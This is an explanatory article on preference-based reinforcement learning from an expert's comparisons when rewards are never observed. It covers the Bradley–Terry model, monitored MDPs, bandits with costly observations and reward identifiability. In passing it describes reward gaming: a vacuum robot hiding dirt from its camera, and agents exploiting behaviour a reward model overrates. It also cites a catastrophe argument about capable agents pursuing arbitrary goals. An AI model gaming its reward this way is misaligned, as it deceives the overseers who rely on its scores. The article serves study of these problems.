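# Learning from an expert's preferences when rewards are never observed

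## The setting: an agent that acts but never sees a reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Preference-based reinforcement learning is a variant in which the agent still acts, and some behaviour is still better than other behaviour, but the agent never sees a reward. It learns which behaviour is better only by asking an expert to compare two pieces of behaviour.

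Researchers have used the approach to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models. For language models, it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. The survey treats RLHF as the wider term because it also includes numerical ratings, corrections and advice in ordinary language. Comparisons between two pieces of behaviour remain the most common kind of feedback.

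### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Take a cart on a track with a pole hinged on top, a standard exercise in which the agent must keep the pole upright. The terms are:

- state: the situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of the cart and the tilt of the pole;
- action: a choice open to the agent in that state, such as pushing the cart left or right;
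- transition: the move from one state to the next. The MDP gives each possible next state a probability, which depends only on the current state and action and not on anything earlier (hence "Markov");
- reward: a number for each step, such as 1 for every moment the pole stays up;
- policy: a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state;
- trajectory: the sequence of states and actions that comes from running a policy for some number of steps;
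- value of a policy: the total reward the policy earns on average over an episode, meaning one run from a starting state to the end.

The total reward of a trajectory τ with H steps is R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, where r_t is the reward at step t. The value of a policy is the average of R(τ) over the trajectories it produces. An average is necessary because the policy may pick actions at random and the environment may respond at random. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which changes how the total is calculated but leaves the problem the same.

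*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses a much smaller MDP with a single decision. From the start state s0, action a leads to either s1 or s3 by chance, and action b always leads to s2. The episode then ends. The expert ranks s1 above s2 and s2 above s3, so action a risks the worst outcome for a chance at the best, while action b guarantees the middle one.

For example, if s1 has a reward of 2, s2 a reward of 1 and s3 a reward of 0, and action a leads to s1 with probability p, then the policy "always a" has value 2p and "always b" has value 1. When p is 0.6, "always a" has value 1.2 and is the better policy. A policy that tosses a fair coin between the two actions has value 1.1.

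### Known, observed and unobserved reward

The difficulty of this small problem depends on what the agent has to find out for itself. Assumptions about that differ between reinforcement learning papers and are often stated in a single line.

Suppose the agent knows the reward function because the programmer has supplied the numbers 2, 1 and 0. If it also knows p, it only needs to plan, by comparing 2p with 1. If it does not know p, it takes action a many times and counts how often s1 comes up. Much of the theory of exploration assumes a known reward. For example, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) proves a limit on how much reward an agent has to lose while it learns the transition probabilities, given that it already knows the reward function.

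In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent starts without knowing the rewards but sees one each time it acts. For example, it takes action a, lands in s1 and receives a reward of 2. This is mostly not much harder than knowing the rewards in advance. Azar and colleagues assume known rewards but remark that extending their algorithm to unknown rewards "poses no real difficulty". *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) also assumes known rewards, only to simplify the exposition, on the ground that the unknown transitions are the main source of difficulty.

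The small example shows why. The agent needs dozens of tries of action a to estimate p reasonably well, but it learns all three rewards long before then. The first visit to s1 reveals the 2, the first visit to s3 reveals the 0, and a single try of action b reveals the 1. If the rewards are noisy, the agent has to average them, but the same visits supply the data. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) argue more generally that a sound exploration strategy has to visit every state and action that matters many times anyway, and that this experience is enough to learn the reward.

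So theorists can treat known and observed rewards as the same case without losing much. The argument fails when the agent cannot see the reward. The agent takes action a, lands in s1, and records that it landed there. After a thousand episodes it may know p to within a few percentage points, but it still has no evidence on whether s1 is better than s2.

Rewards determine which policy is best even when the agent can't observe them. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but its task is the same because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) classes a problem whose rewards are never observable as "hopeless"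 for an agent on its own, since any policy could be optimal (the next section works through the proof), but the expert makes the problem solvable.

Several related problems are easier in one respect, because the agent eventually sees some true rewards, whereas an agent that learns only from preferences never sees any. In the reward-free exploration that Jin and colleagues study, the agent explores without any reward, but it then receives complete reward functions and must plan for each of them from the data it has already gathered. In active reinforcement learning, the agent can see any reward by accepting a penalty. Kazemipour and colleagues study environments where some rewards are visible some of the time, for example only in areas with working sensors. The exception is the extreme case of their setting, where no reward is ever visible.

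### Why the expert compares

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli described this setting in their 2012 paper, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their agent acts in an MDP that has a reward function, but it "will not be able to observe rewards" and must get all its information about the quality of policies from an expert. The expert looks at two short trajectories and picks the better one.

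They ask for comparisons because the alternatives are difficult. Writing down how a machine should behave takes time and detailed knowledge of the system. The machine can instead learn from demonstrations, but demonstrating a behaviour on a complex robot may be impossible. A person who can't steer the robot through a movement may still recognise the movement when the robot makes it, or see that one attempt came closer than another.

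Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, make the same argument and add that reward functions are hard to write by hand. For example, it is unclear what formula, computed from a robot's sensors, would capture cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the simple example of a robot vacuum cleaner that may cover dirt up if it is rewarded when its camera shows none.

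Demonstrations have limits even where people can give them. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, generally cannot identify that function reliably, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. It is also hard to use this method to produce an agent better than the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

A person could instead watch the agent and enter a reward at every step, which would make the problem ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues rejected this because it would take too much human time, since the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They also found that in some domains people can give comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

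A comparison of two trajectories carries less information than a pair of scores, as Wang and colleagues point out. The rewards of two trajectories show which one is better, but they can't be recovered from that ranking alone. Wirth and colleagues leave open whether a person's scores would be reliable enough to provide the extra information.

"Expert" is a loose word for the role. The setting requires a person or program whose answers track the hidden reward better than chance. The contractors who answered questions for Christiano and colleagues had read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. The claim that people can recognise what they cannot demonstrate is plausible, but the 2012 paper did not test it because its expert was a program.

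### The loop and its two budgets

Most methods repeat the same few steps. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a round in roughly this way:

1. The agent chooses two policies and runs each one in the environment, which gives two trajectories.
2. It decides whether to ask about them. If it does, the expert looks at both and says which is better.
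3. It adds the answer to its records and refits its reward model, which is its running estimate of the hidden reward.
4. It runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with the reward model in place of the missing reward, obtains a new policy, and starts another round.

In the small example, the agent might run action a and reach s1, then run action b and reach s2. The expert prefers s1. In the next round, action a leads to s3, and the expert prefers the trajectory with action b. The two answers do not conflict, because the expert judges what happened in each run. The agent has to combine those judgements with its estimate of p before it can evaluate the actions.

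The details vary between methods. Wilson and colleagues start both trajectories from the same state, which keeps the comparison clean but requires a simulator that can start in any state. Christiano and colleagues do not rely on such a simulator, so their clips usually begin in different states. Their agent acts, asks questions and refits its reward model all at the same time, without waiting for the person. Some methods, including the 2012 method, fit a policy directly to the answers without a reward model. Wang and colleagues allow questions only about trajectories the agent has produced, because a person may be unable to judge artificial ones.

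Because of that last restriction, the agent must reach s3 before it can ask about s3, and in a large environment that can take a long sequence of correct actions. Wirth and colleagues note that the expert gives feedback only on the pairs the agent asks about. The learning problem therefore includes choosing both where to go and what to ask.

The loop therefore has two counts to keep low. The episode count is how many times the agent must run in the environment, and the query count is how many questions it must ask the expert. Theorists call these sample complexity and query complexity, and Wang and colleagues keep them strictly separate. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the episode count.

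Which budget is tighter depends on the application. Wilson and colleagues give their agent a simulator, so episodes are easy to run and they try to minimize only the number of questions. With a physical robot, each episode takes time and may cause damage. *UBP2* (2026) treats both budgets as tight and has the agent learn without earlier data or a ready-made model of the environment.

If an agent asks about every trajectory, its queries grow in proportion to its episodes, and it has to stop for an answer each time. This is impractical for most methods. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the agent collect all its exploratory trajectories before the experts give any feedback. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' second algorithm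 takes an intermediate approach. It gathers a batch of trajectory pairs and sends the most informative ones to the expert together, so several people can answer in parallel. These methods run more episodes, which a computer can often generate easily, in order to ask fewer questions.

### From a hidden reward to an answer

To learn anything about the reward from the answers, the agent needs an assumption about how the one produces the other. The usual assumption is that the expert tends to prefer the trajectory with more total reward, and errs more often when the two are close. A link function turns the difference in reward into a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, the link function is the logistic curve:

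P(expert prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))))

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the two trajectories have equal reward, the expert prefers each with probability 0.5. If their rewards differ by 1, the expert prefers the one with the higher reward with probability 0.73. This rises to 0.88 for a difference of 2 and 0.98 for a difference of 4. With the illustrative rewards above, the expert prefers s1 to s2 with probability 0.73, s2 to s3 with the same probability, and s1 to s3 with probability 0.88. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

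The formula uses only each trajectory's total reward. Suppose one trajectory earns 0, 1 and 1 over three steps and another earns 1, 0 and 0. The totals are 2 and 1, so the expert prefers the first with probability 0.73, but the preference doesn't show which step made the difference. The formula also makes the scale of rewards matter, unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, where multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best. In this example, multiplying by ten would make the expert prefer the first trajectory almost every time instead of 73% of the time.

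The agent uses the formula in reverse, to estimate rewards from choices. If an expert picked s1 over s2 in 73 of 100 independent comparisons, the best estimate of the difference in reward would be ln(73/27), or about 1. A person would not consider the same question afresh a hundred times, so learners usually ask about many different pairs and look for the reward model that makes the whole set of answers most probable. The fitting penalizes the model for each answer by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.31 for an answer given a probability of 0.73, and about four times as large, 1.31, for one given 0.27.

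The expert's answers can be pooled because the same reward model applies to every pair of trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues take the reward to be a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. Each answer narrows down the weights, and therefore the estimated reward of trajectories the expert has never seen. Christiano and colleagues use neural networks for the same purpose.

The Bradley–Terry model is still the standard choice. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses it to generate answers from a reward the agent never observes. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) likewise describes an annotator who answers from an internal reward function the learner cannot access. The Bradley–Terry model is more a convenient assumption than an established fact about people, and several authors have changed it. Wilson and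 colleagues use the normal curve instead of the logistic, and their expert judges how closely a trajectory resembles what a target policy would have done.

Christiano and colleagues keep the logistic curve but assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy questions. A difference of 2 then gives a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.88, and the probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) drops the assumption that the person weighs everything that contributes to the reward. Its model has a separate setting for each feature in each question. A setting of zero means that the person did not attend to that feature, so the model predicts the answer as if the feature did not exist.

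## Theory: why acting alone says nothing about policy quality

An agent that never sees a reward can still learn how its environment works, including where each action leads and how to reach a distant state, but it cannot tell from this which of two policies is better. The proof uses only the definition of an MDP and Bayes' rule.

### The likelihood of a run

Suppose the agent starts in state s, takes action a, lands in s′, takes action a′, lands in s″, and so on. The probability of the whole record is

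μ(s) × π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) × π(a′ | s, a, s′) × P(s″ | s′, a′) × …

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, each π term is the probability that the agent picks that action given its record so far, and each P term is a transition probability. The reward function appears in none of these terms. The transition probabilities do not depend on it. The agent's choices do not depend on it either, because the record contains no rewards. The record therefore has the same probability under every reward function, however long it is and however the agent explored.

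Bayes' rule updates the agent's belief in each reward function by multiplying it by the probability of the record under that function, then rescaling so that all the beliefs add up to 1. Here that probability is the same for every reward function, so the beliefs don't change. An agent that assigns equal probability to two reward functions before acting still does so after a million episodes.

To get from rewards to a policy's value, let d(s) be the average number of times the policy visits state s in an episode, and let r(s) be the reward there. The value is the sum of d(s) × r(s) over all states. *CrossBFM* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, uses this separation of visits from rewards to train an agent before anyone has chosen a reward. The agent learns which states its policies visit, and it can evaluate the policies as soon as someone supplies the rewards.

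For two policies with visit counts d₁ and d₂, the difference in value is the sum of (d₁(s) − d₂(s)) × r(s) over all states s. If every reward changes sign, so does this difference, and the better policy becomes the worse one. The record is equally probable under both versions of the reward, so it can't show which policy is better. The only exception is two policies with the same visit counts, which have the same value whatever the reward.

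In the three-outcome example, suppose the agent takes action a 1,000 times and lands in s1 600 times and in s3 400 times. It can then estimate p as 0.6, give or take 0.03. With the earlier rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for s1, s2 and s3, action a has an expected reward of about 1.2 and action b has 1, so a is better. If the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 instead, a's expected reward is about 0.8 and b is better. The probability of the agent's record is p⁶⁰⁰ × (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰ in both cases, so the record can't show which rewards are correct. Another 1,000 runs would narrow the estimate of p but wouldn't help the agent choose between a and b.

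The agent can learn more by asking an expert one question than by acting alone. If it thought these two cases equally likely, a single answer preferring s1 to s3 would raise its confidence that action a is better from 50% to 88% under the Bradley–Terry model.

### Assumptions that would break the argument

The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs about rewards are independent of its beliefs about transitions. It doesn't rule out an agent that starts with useful beliefs about the reward. Suppose the agent initially expects s1 to be worth 1.5, s2 to be worth 1 and s3 to be worth nothing. Action a then looks better if p is above 2/3, which the agent can check by trying a. Acting can therefore change which policy looks best, even though the agent learns nothing new about the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) likewise allows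 that some policies may look better than others under the prior, even to a completely uninformed agent.

An agent may also assume that visible features predict rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* tests this with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for overwatering and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor, but it sees these rewards only some of the time. A neural network learned to predict the missing rewards from what the robot could see. This produced near-optimal behaviour in environments that an agent treating every state separately cannot solve. The network sometimes extrapolated wrongly, which the paper addresses by fitting several reward models and training the policy against the ones that rate it worst. Unlike an agent that learns only from preferences, this robot had some true rewards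 to extrapolate from.

Someone's preferences may also have shaped the environment before the agent arrived. If a robot enters a library where the books are in alphabetical order, the order is evidence about what the librarian wants. In the formula, the starting probability μ(s) then depends on the reward. Transitions can depend on it too, for example if a supervisor stops the robot whenever something goes wrong. Programmers usually end an episode of the cart-and-pole task when the pole falls, and an agent that knew this convention could guess that falling is bad. In these cases the agent is learning from a person, and it needs an assumption about how that person's wishes affect what it sees.

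Marklund and colleagues measure in bits how much information a reward model contains about the true reward, and show that the designer must provide at least that many bits. A model built from 100 yes-or-no answers can therefore contain at most 100 bits. A model built from no answers contains none, and an agent that maximizes it pursues an essentially arbitrary goal.

Marklund and colleagues argue that capably pursuing an arbitrary goal can be worse than acting at random. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, whereas a very capable one might rearrange the world to reach its goal. This conclusion depends on both the missing reward and their assumption that most outcomes a capable agent could bring about are much worse than the present state of affairs.

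### No way to measure progress

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a plot of reward per episode shows whether the agent is improving and when it has levelled off. An agent that never observes rewards can't produce this plot, so it can't detect by acting alone whether its latest policy change made its behaviour better or worse.

The agent can measure how precise its transition estimates are, but without the rewards it can't tell how precise they need to be. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, action a is better whenever p is above 0.5, so an estimate of 0.6 ± 0.03 is enough to choose a. If s2 were worth 1.2, the threshold would be 0.6, and a thousand runs would not be enough to tell which action is better. Reward-free exploration avoids the problem by gathering enough data for every possible reward function, which takes more episodes than a single known reward function would need.

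An agent can track its score under a reward model fitted to an expert's answers, but a rising score may mean either that its behaviour has improved or that it has found behaviour the model scores too highly. Researchers who use a simulated expert can check the hidden reward to see which has happened, but the agent can't see that reward, so it has to ask the expert again.

### Why optimism fails

Many reinforcement learning algorithms explore by optimism, meaning that the agent acts as if uncertain options were as good as the evidence allows. When the agent sees rewards, it can correct its overestimates. It tries the option that might be best, repeats it if it is good, and otherwise lowers its estimate and tries something else.

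*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how the rule fails when rewards are hidden. In its example, a corridor has a small coin worth 0.1 at the left end and a large coin worth 1 at the right end. The agent starts one cell from the small coin. Suppose it initially estimates that each coin is worth 10. If it can see rewards, it takes the nearby coin, sees 0.1 and lowers its estimate for that coin. It then tries the right end, finds the larger reward and eventually settles there.

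In the second version of the corridor, the agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, and pushing the button costs something. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing it, since the agent earns the reward whether or not it sees it. The optimistic agent compares three plans:

- push the button and collect the large coin;
- leave the button alone and collect the large coin;
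- leave the button alone and collect the small coin.

The agent believes both coins are worth 10, so it picks the last plan, which has no fee and the shortest walk. It collects the small coin, sees no reward, and so has no reason to change its estimate. It does the same thing in every later episode.

More frequent rewards elsewhere don't help. If every empty cell carries a visible penalty that grows with distance from the large coin, the agent still takes the small coin, because this ends the penalties soonest. Posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one plausible reward function at random and acts as if it were true, has the same weakness. Pushing the button changes only what the agent sees, so it is a waste under every reward function the agent might draw. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about any setting where the agent gives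 up some reward to observe a reward. Observing is always the worse choice for the current step, but an agent that never does it learns nothing about the rewards.

Parisi and colleagues propose separating exploration from estimates of value. At each step, their agent finds the combination of state and action it has tried least often. If that count is too low for the time elapsed, the agent heads for that combination by the quickest route it knows. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks most rewarding. Since the agent can always see where it has been, hidden rewards can't mislead its exploration, and it eventually pushes the button.

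The experiments used small grid worlds, with 100 runs for each combination of method and environment. Optimism did best when the environment was predictable and all rewards were visible. When the program hid coins and penalties at random half the time, optimistic agents often settled on inferior policies. Only the new method found the best policy in the large majority of runs in every environment. Its guarantee requires that the agent can see every reward under some circumstances, so it doesn't cover an agent that never sees a reward. Some methods for training language models on preferences do use optimism, but in those methods the agent gets feedback on the behaviour it has just tried.

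### Monitored MDPs and the worst-case policy

The corridor with the button is an example of a monitored MDP, a framework that Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. It adds a second process, the monitor, to an ordinary MDP. The monitor has its own states, such as "on" and "off", and its own penalties. At each step it shows the agent either the true reward or a blank. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, including rewards it did not see, minus the monitoring penalties.

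A monitored MDP is solvable if at least one policy is best under every reward function that the agent can never rule out. Otherwise it is unsolvable, and the agent can never know whether its policy is the best. In the extreme case, called hopeless, every policy is best under some reward function that the agent can't rule out. This happens, for example, when the rewards are never visible.

For unsolvable cases, Kazemipour and colleagues use a worst-case rule in which the agent assumes that any reward it can never see is the lowest possible one, then finds the best policy. In their illustration, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold bars, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent can never see the result of going left, so under the worst-case rule it goes up, even if the treasure is there.

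An agent that follows the worst-case rule while learning has little reason to look for unseen rewards, because it assumes the worst about them. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between episodes in which the agent tries to see rewards it has not yet seen and episodes in which it follows the rule. The agent also has to decide when to stop looking. A long run of failed attempts does not prove that a reward is permanently hidden, because if the monitor shows the reward 5% of the time, the agent has about an 8% chance of not seeing it in 50 tries.

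The agent provably comes close to the worst-case policy on all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If ρ falls from 1 to 0.05, the limit becomes 20 times larger. In one test, some cells carried a penalty of 10 that the monitor never showed. The new agent learned to avoid those cells, while an agent using the earlier exploration method kept entering them because nothing corrected its initial guess. Caution was bound to do well in this test because the hidden rewards were the worst possible. If the cells had held a large positive reward, the cautious agent would have missed it.

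In the hopeless case, the worst-case rule cannot distinguish action a from action b, since it assigns the lowest possible reward to s1, s2 and s3. This framework leaves out the information an expert provides by comparing trajectories, because its monitor can only show the exact reward or nothing.

### The price of looking

Some agents can choose to see a reward by accepting a penalty, a middle case between always seeing rewards and never seeing them. Theorists have mostly studied this case in bandit problems, which have no states. The agent chooses from the same few actions in each of T rounds. Theorists measure its performance by regret, the total it loses compared with always choosing the best single action.

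Bandits with paid observations are a kind of partial monitoring, in which the learner's feedback may not include its loss. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) classified most games with two possible outcomes as trivial, easy, hard or hopeless. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification for all games with finitely many actions and outcomes, even when an opponent chooses the outcomes.

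The example is a simple spam filter. The filter can label a message "spam" or "not spam", which incurs a loss of 1 if the label is wrong, but it receives no feedback. It can also answer "don't know", which incurs a loss of c and reveals the correct label. The table gives the worst-case regret of the best possible learner, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Class | Regret over T rounds | Version of the spam filter |
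|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | "Don't know" is free |
| Easy | √T | "Don't know" costs at most 1/2 |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | "Don't know" costs more than 1/2 |
| Hopeless | proportional to T | "Don't know" is unavailable |

The threshold is 1/2 because a filter with no information about a message has an expected loss of 1/2 if it guesses. If the penalty for asking is lower than that, the filter can ask whenever it is unsure without increasing its expected loss. If the penalty is higher, asking is never the best choice for the current message, so the filter can only get information by accepting a higher expected loss on that message.

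Without the "don't know" option, the filter gets no feedback, like an agent that never sees a reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether all the messages are spam or none are. Whatever rule the filter follows, it will make 500,000 mistakes on average over a million messages, while always using the better of the two labels would produce none.

Ordinary bandits are easy in this classification, but Krueger and colleagues place bandits with a penalty for observing rewards in the hard class. The two problems differ in how much reward the learner loses while telling two similar actions apart. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse action loses only the small gap between their average rewards. When observing is penalized, the learner loses the full penalty with every observation, however small the gap.

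### Balancing looks against mistakes

Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, derive the T^(2/3) rate in a few lines. Suppose the learner looks at the reward in the first n rounds, at a price of c each, and then stops looking. The looks cost cn. An average of n noisy observations is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the learner loses about K/√n per round by choosing the wrong action, where K is a constant that depends on the problem. Over T rounds this comes to KT/√n, and the total loss is at most about

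L(n) = cn + KT/√n.

More looks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest where the slope is zero:

c − KT/(2n^(3/2)) = 0, which gives n = (KT/2c)^(2/3).

At the best n, the total loss is about 1.89 × c^(1/3) × (KT)^(2/3), and mistakes add exactly twice as much to it as looks do. The table shows the trade-off for a million rounds with c = K = 1.

| Looks | Cost of looks | Cost of mistakes | Total loss |
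|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 6,300 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 18,900 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 7,100 | 27,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

The best plan is to observe the reward in about 0.6% of rounds, for a total loss of 18,900. When observing rewards adds no loss, the total is on the scale of √T, or 1,000. If the loss added by each observation rises to 8, the best number of observations falls to a quarter of what it was and the total loss doubles.

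Tucker and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. Their proof uses a set of coins, all fair except one that comes up heads slightly more often. For a million rounds, with 1 subtracted from the learner's total for each look at a reward, they set that coin's chance of heads at 50.5%. The learner loses thousands either way, because finding the better coin takes something like 10,000 looks, and failing to find it loses 0.005 per round, or about 5,000 in total.

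The T^(2/3) rate applies to the hardest problems, where the gap between actions is small enough to take many observations to detect but large enough to matter. If one action is better by a fixed margin, the learner can soon identify it with confidence and stop observing rewards. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) gives an algorithm whose loss in this case grows only with the logarithm of T. The same algorithm keeps the T^(2/3) rate when an opponent sets the rewards and the learner has to keep observing them.

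When the rewards are stable and the learner faces the same choice each round, it should look first and then stop looking. A round without a look teaches the learner nothing, so if it had no reason to look in one round, it has no reason to look in the next. *The Price of Knowledge* (Schur, Lago and Fiez, 2026) proves that a learner can do just as well if it always follows this pattern, even when the penalty for looking differs between actions.

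One more look rarely changes which action appears best, so a learner that values looks one at a time will put almost no value on the next one and stop too early. Krueger and colleagues instead have the learner estimate how many looks in a row it would take to change its choice, and take them only if their total cost is small compared with the expected loss from committing now. Tucker and colleagues found in simulations that this rule stopped sooner than their own methods but settled on the wrong action more often, which did the most harm when the gap was large or many rounds were left.

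In an MDP, the agent can also choose which states' rewards to observe. Krueger and colleagues point out that learning the transitions incurs no query cost, so the agent may do best to explore first and query rewards later. It should not query the reward of a state that it will visit whatever it does, such as the opening position in chess, because knowing that reward can't affect any decision.

These results do not carry over directly to an expert who compares trajectories, because they concern a numerical reward for a single action. They also measure the penalty for observing a reward in the same units as the reward itself, whereas there is no natural way to convert an expert's time into a robot's performance. The formula does, however, connect this setting to the one where the learner never observes rewards. With a million rounds and K equal to 1, the best number of observations falls to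 one when the penalty reaches 500,000. Krueger and colleagues note that if the penalty is high enough, the learner may do best never to observe a reward and simply to choose the action that its initial beliefs favour.

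## Theory: what an expert's answers can reveal

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. The full reward function is usually not identifiable from an expert's comparisons, even when the agent already knows how its environment works, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same answers. The comparisons can often identify the best policy, but only under assumptions about how the expert makes mistakes.

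### The added constant

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two total rewards, so adding the same number to both totals doesn't change the probability of either answer. An expert with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for s1, s2 and s3 gives each answer with the same probability as one with rewards of 12, 11 and 10. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that pairwise data identify only differences in reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the answers reveal only the weights that affect those differences. For example, comparisons between trajectories of equal length can't reveal a weight on length.

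A learner can set the constant by convention. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), fixing the reward of one reference action makes the best-fitting reward function unique. Wang and colleagues instead measure every trajectory against one fixed trajectory.

The constant is harmless when every episode has the same number of steps, since it raises the value of every policy equally. It does harm when episodes can end early. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid in which the agent loses 1 for every step it takes to reach a goal. A 3-step route earns −3 and a 10-step route −10, so the shorter route is better. If the learner's reward model adds 2 to every step, the totals become 3 and 10, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. An expert who compares clips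 of equal length gives the same answers under either reward function. Knox and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why researchers often force all episodes to have the same length. Comparing clips of different lengths would also help, because the constant would no longer cancel.

The comparisons also have to connect the items to one another. If the expert compares s1 with s2 and s3 with s4, but never compares across the two pairs, each pair has its own unknown constant and the learner can't rank s1 against s3. The classical condition, which *ResponseRank* (2025) cites, is that a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. Preference data for language models rarely meets this condition, because people usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that these constants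 don't change the best policy, since the model only chooses among responses to the prompt it receives.

### An expert who never makes a mistake

Wang and colleagues prove two impossibility results with the three-outcome MDP, in which action a leads to s1 or s3 and action b always leads to s2. In one, s1 and s3 are equally likely under action a, and the expert makes no mistakes and always prefers s1 to s2, s2 to s3, and s1 to s3. The table shows two rewards that fit these answers perfectly.

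| Rewards for s1, s2, s3 | Value of action a | Value of action b | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, −1 | −0.25 | 0 | b |
| 1, 0, −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | a |

Asking again doesn't help, because the expert would repeat the same three answers. Those answers show that s2 lies between s1 and s3, but not how close it is to either. On a scale from 0 for s3 to 100 for s1, action a is worth 50, while s2 could be worth 1 or 99. An agent that guesses wrong can lose almost half the difference in value between the worst and best outcomes.

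If every action had a certain outcome and the expert ranked complete trajectories, the ranking would be enough to find the best policy, since the agent could reproduce the top trajectory. Comparisons of short clips may not determine the best policy, even when outcomes are certain. Suppose an agent can quit at once and lose 10, or take a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each step loses 4 and worse if each step loses 6, but an expert who compares single steps prefers a detour step to quitting in both cases. Knox and colleagues use a similar example to show that the problem does not depend on chance.

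Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, extend the result to a simplified language model that has m strategies for answering queries and can't always tell which strategy suits which query. They prove that for any training method, there is some reward for which even unlimited, error-free comparisons lead to a poor model. The best available model would earn more by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't show how often real tasks come close to it.

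A small example shows the cause. The model must use one strategy for three different queries, and the numbers below are illustrative.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C has the highest total, but A beats it on two queries out of three. Standard RLHF, which Zhao and colleagues treat as equivalent to scoring each strategy by its rank on every query, picks A. If C earned 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, every comparison would be the same, but A would be the right choice. Like the agent choosing action a, the model has to commit to a strategy before it is clear which case applies.

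### What the expert's mistakes reveal

An expert who makes more mistakes when two rewards are close reveals more than an expert who makes none. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an expert whose rewards for s1, s2 and s3 are 0.5, 0 and −1 prefers s1 to s2 62% of the time and s2 to s3 73% of the time. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −0.5, those percentages are 73% and 62%. The learner can count the mistakes to find out which gap in reward is larger, and then choose the right action.

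Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, with unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley–Terry errors leave strictly less ambiguity about the reward than error-free comparisons do. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on seeing the expert judge each pair many times.

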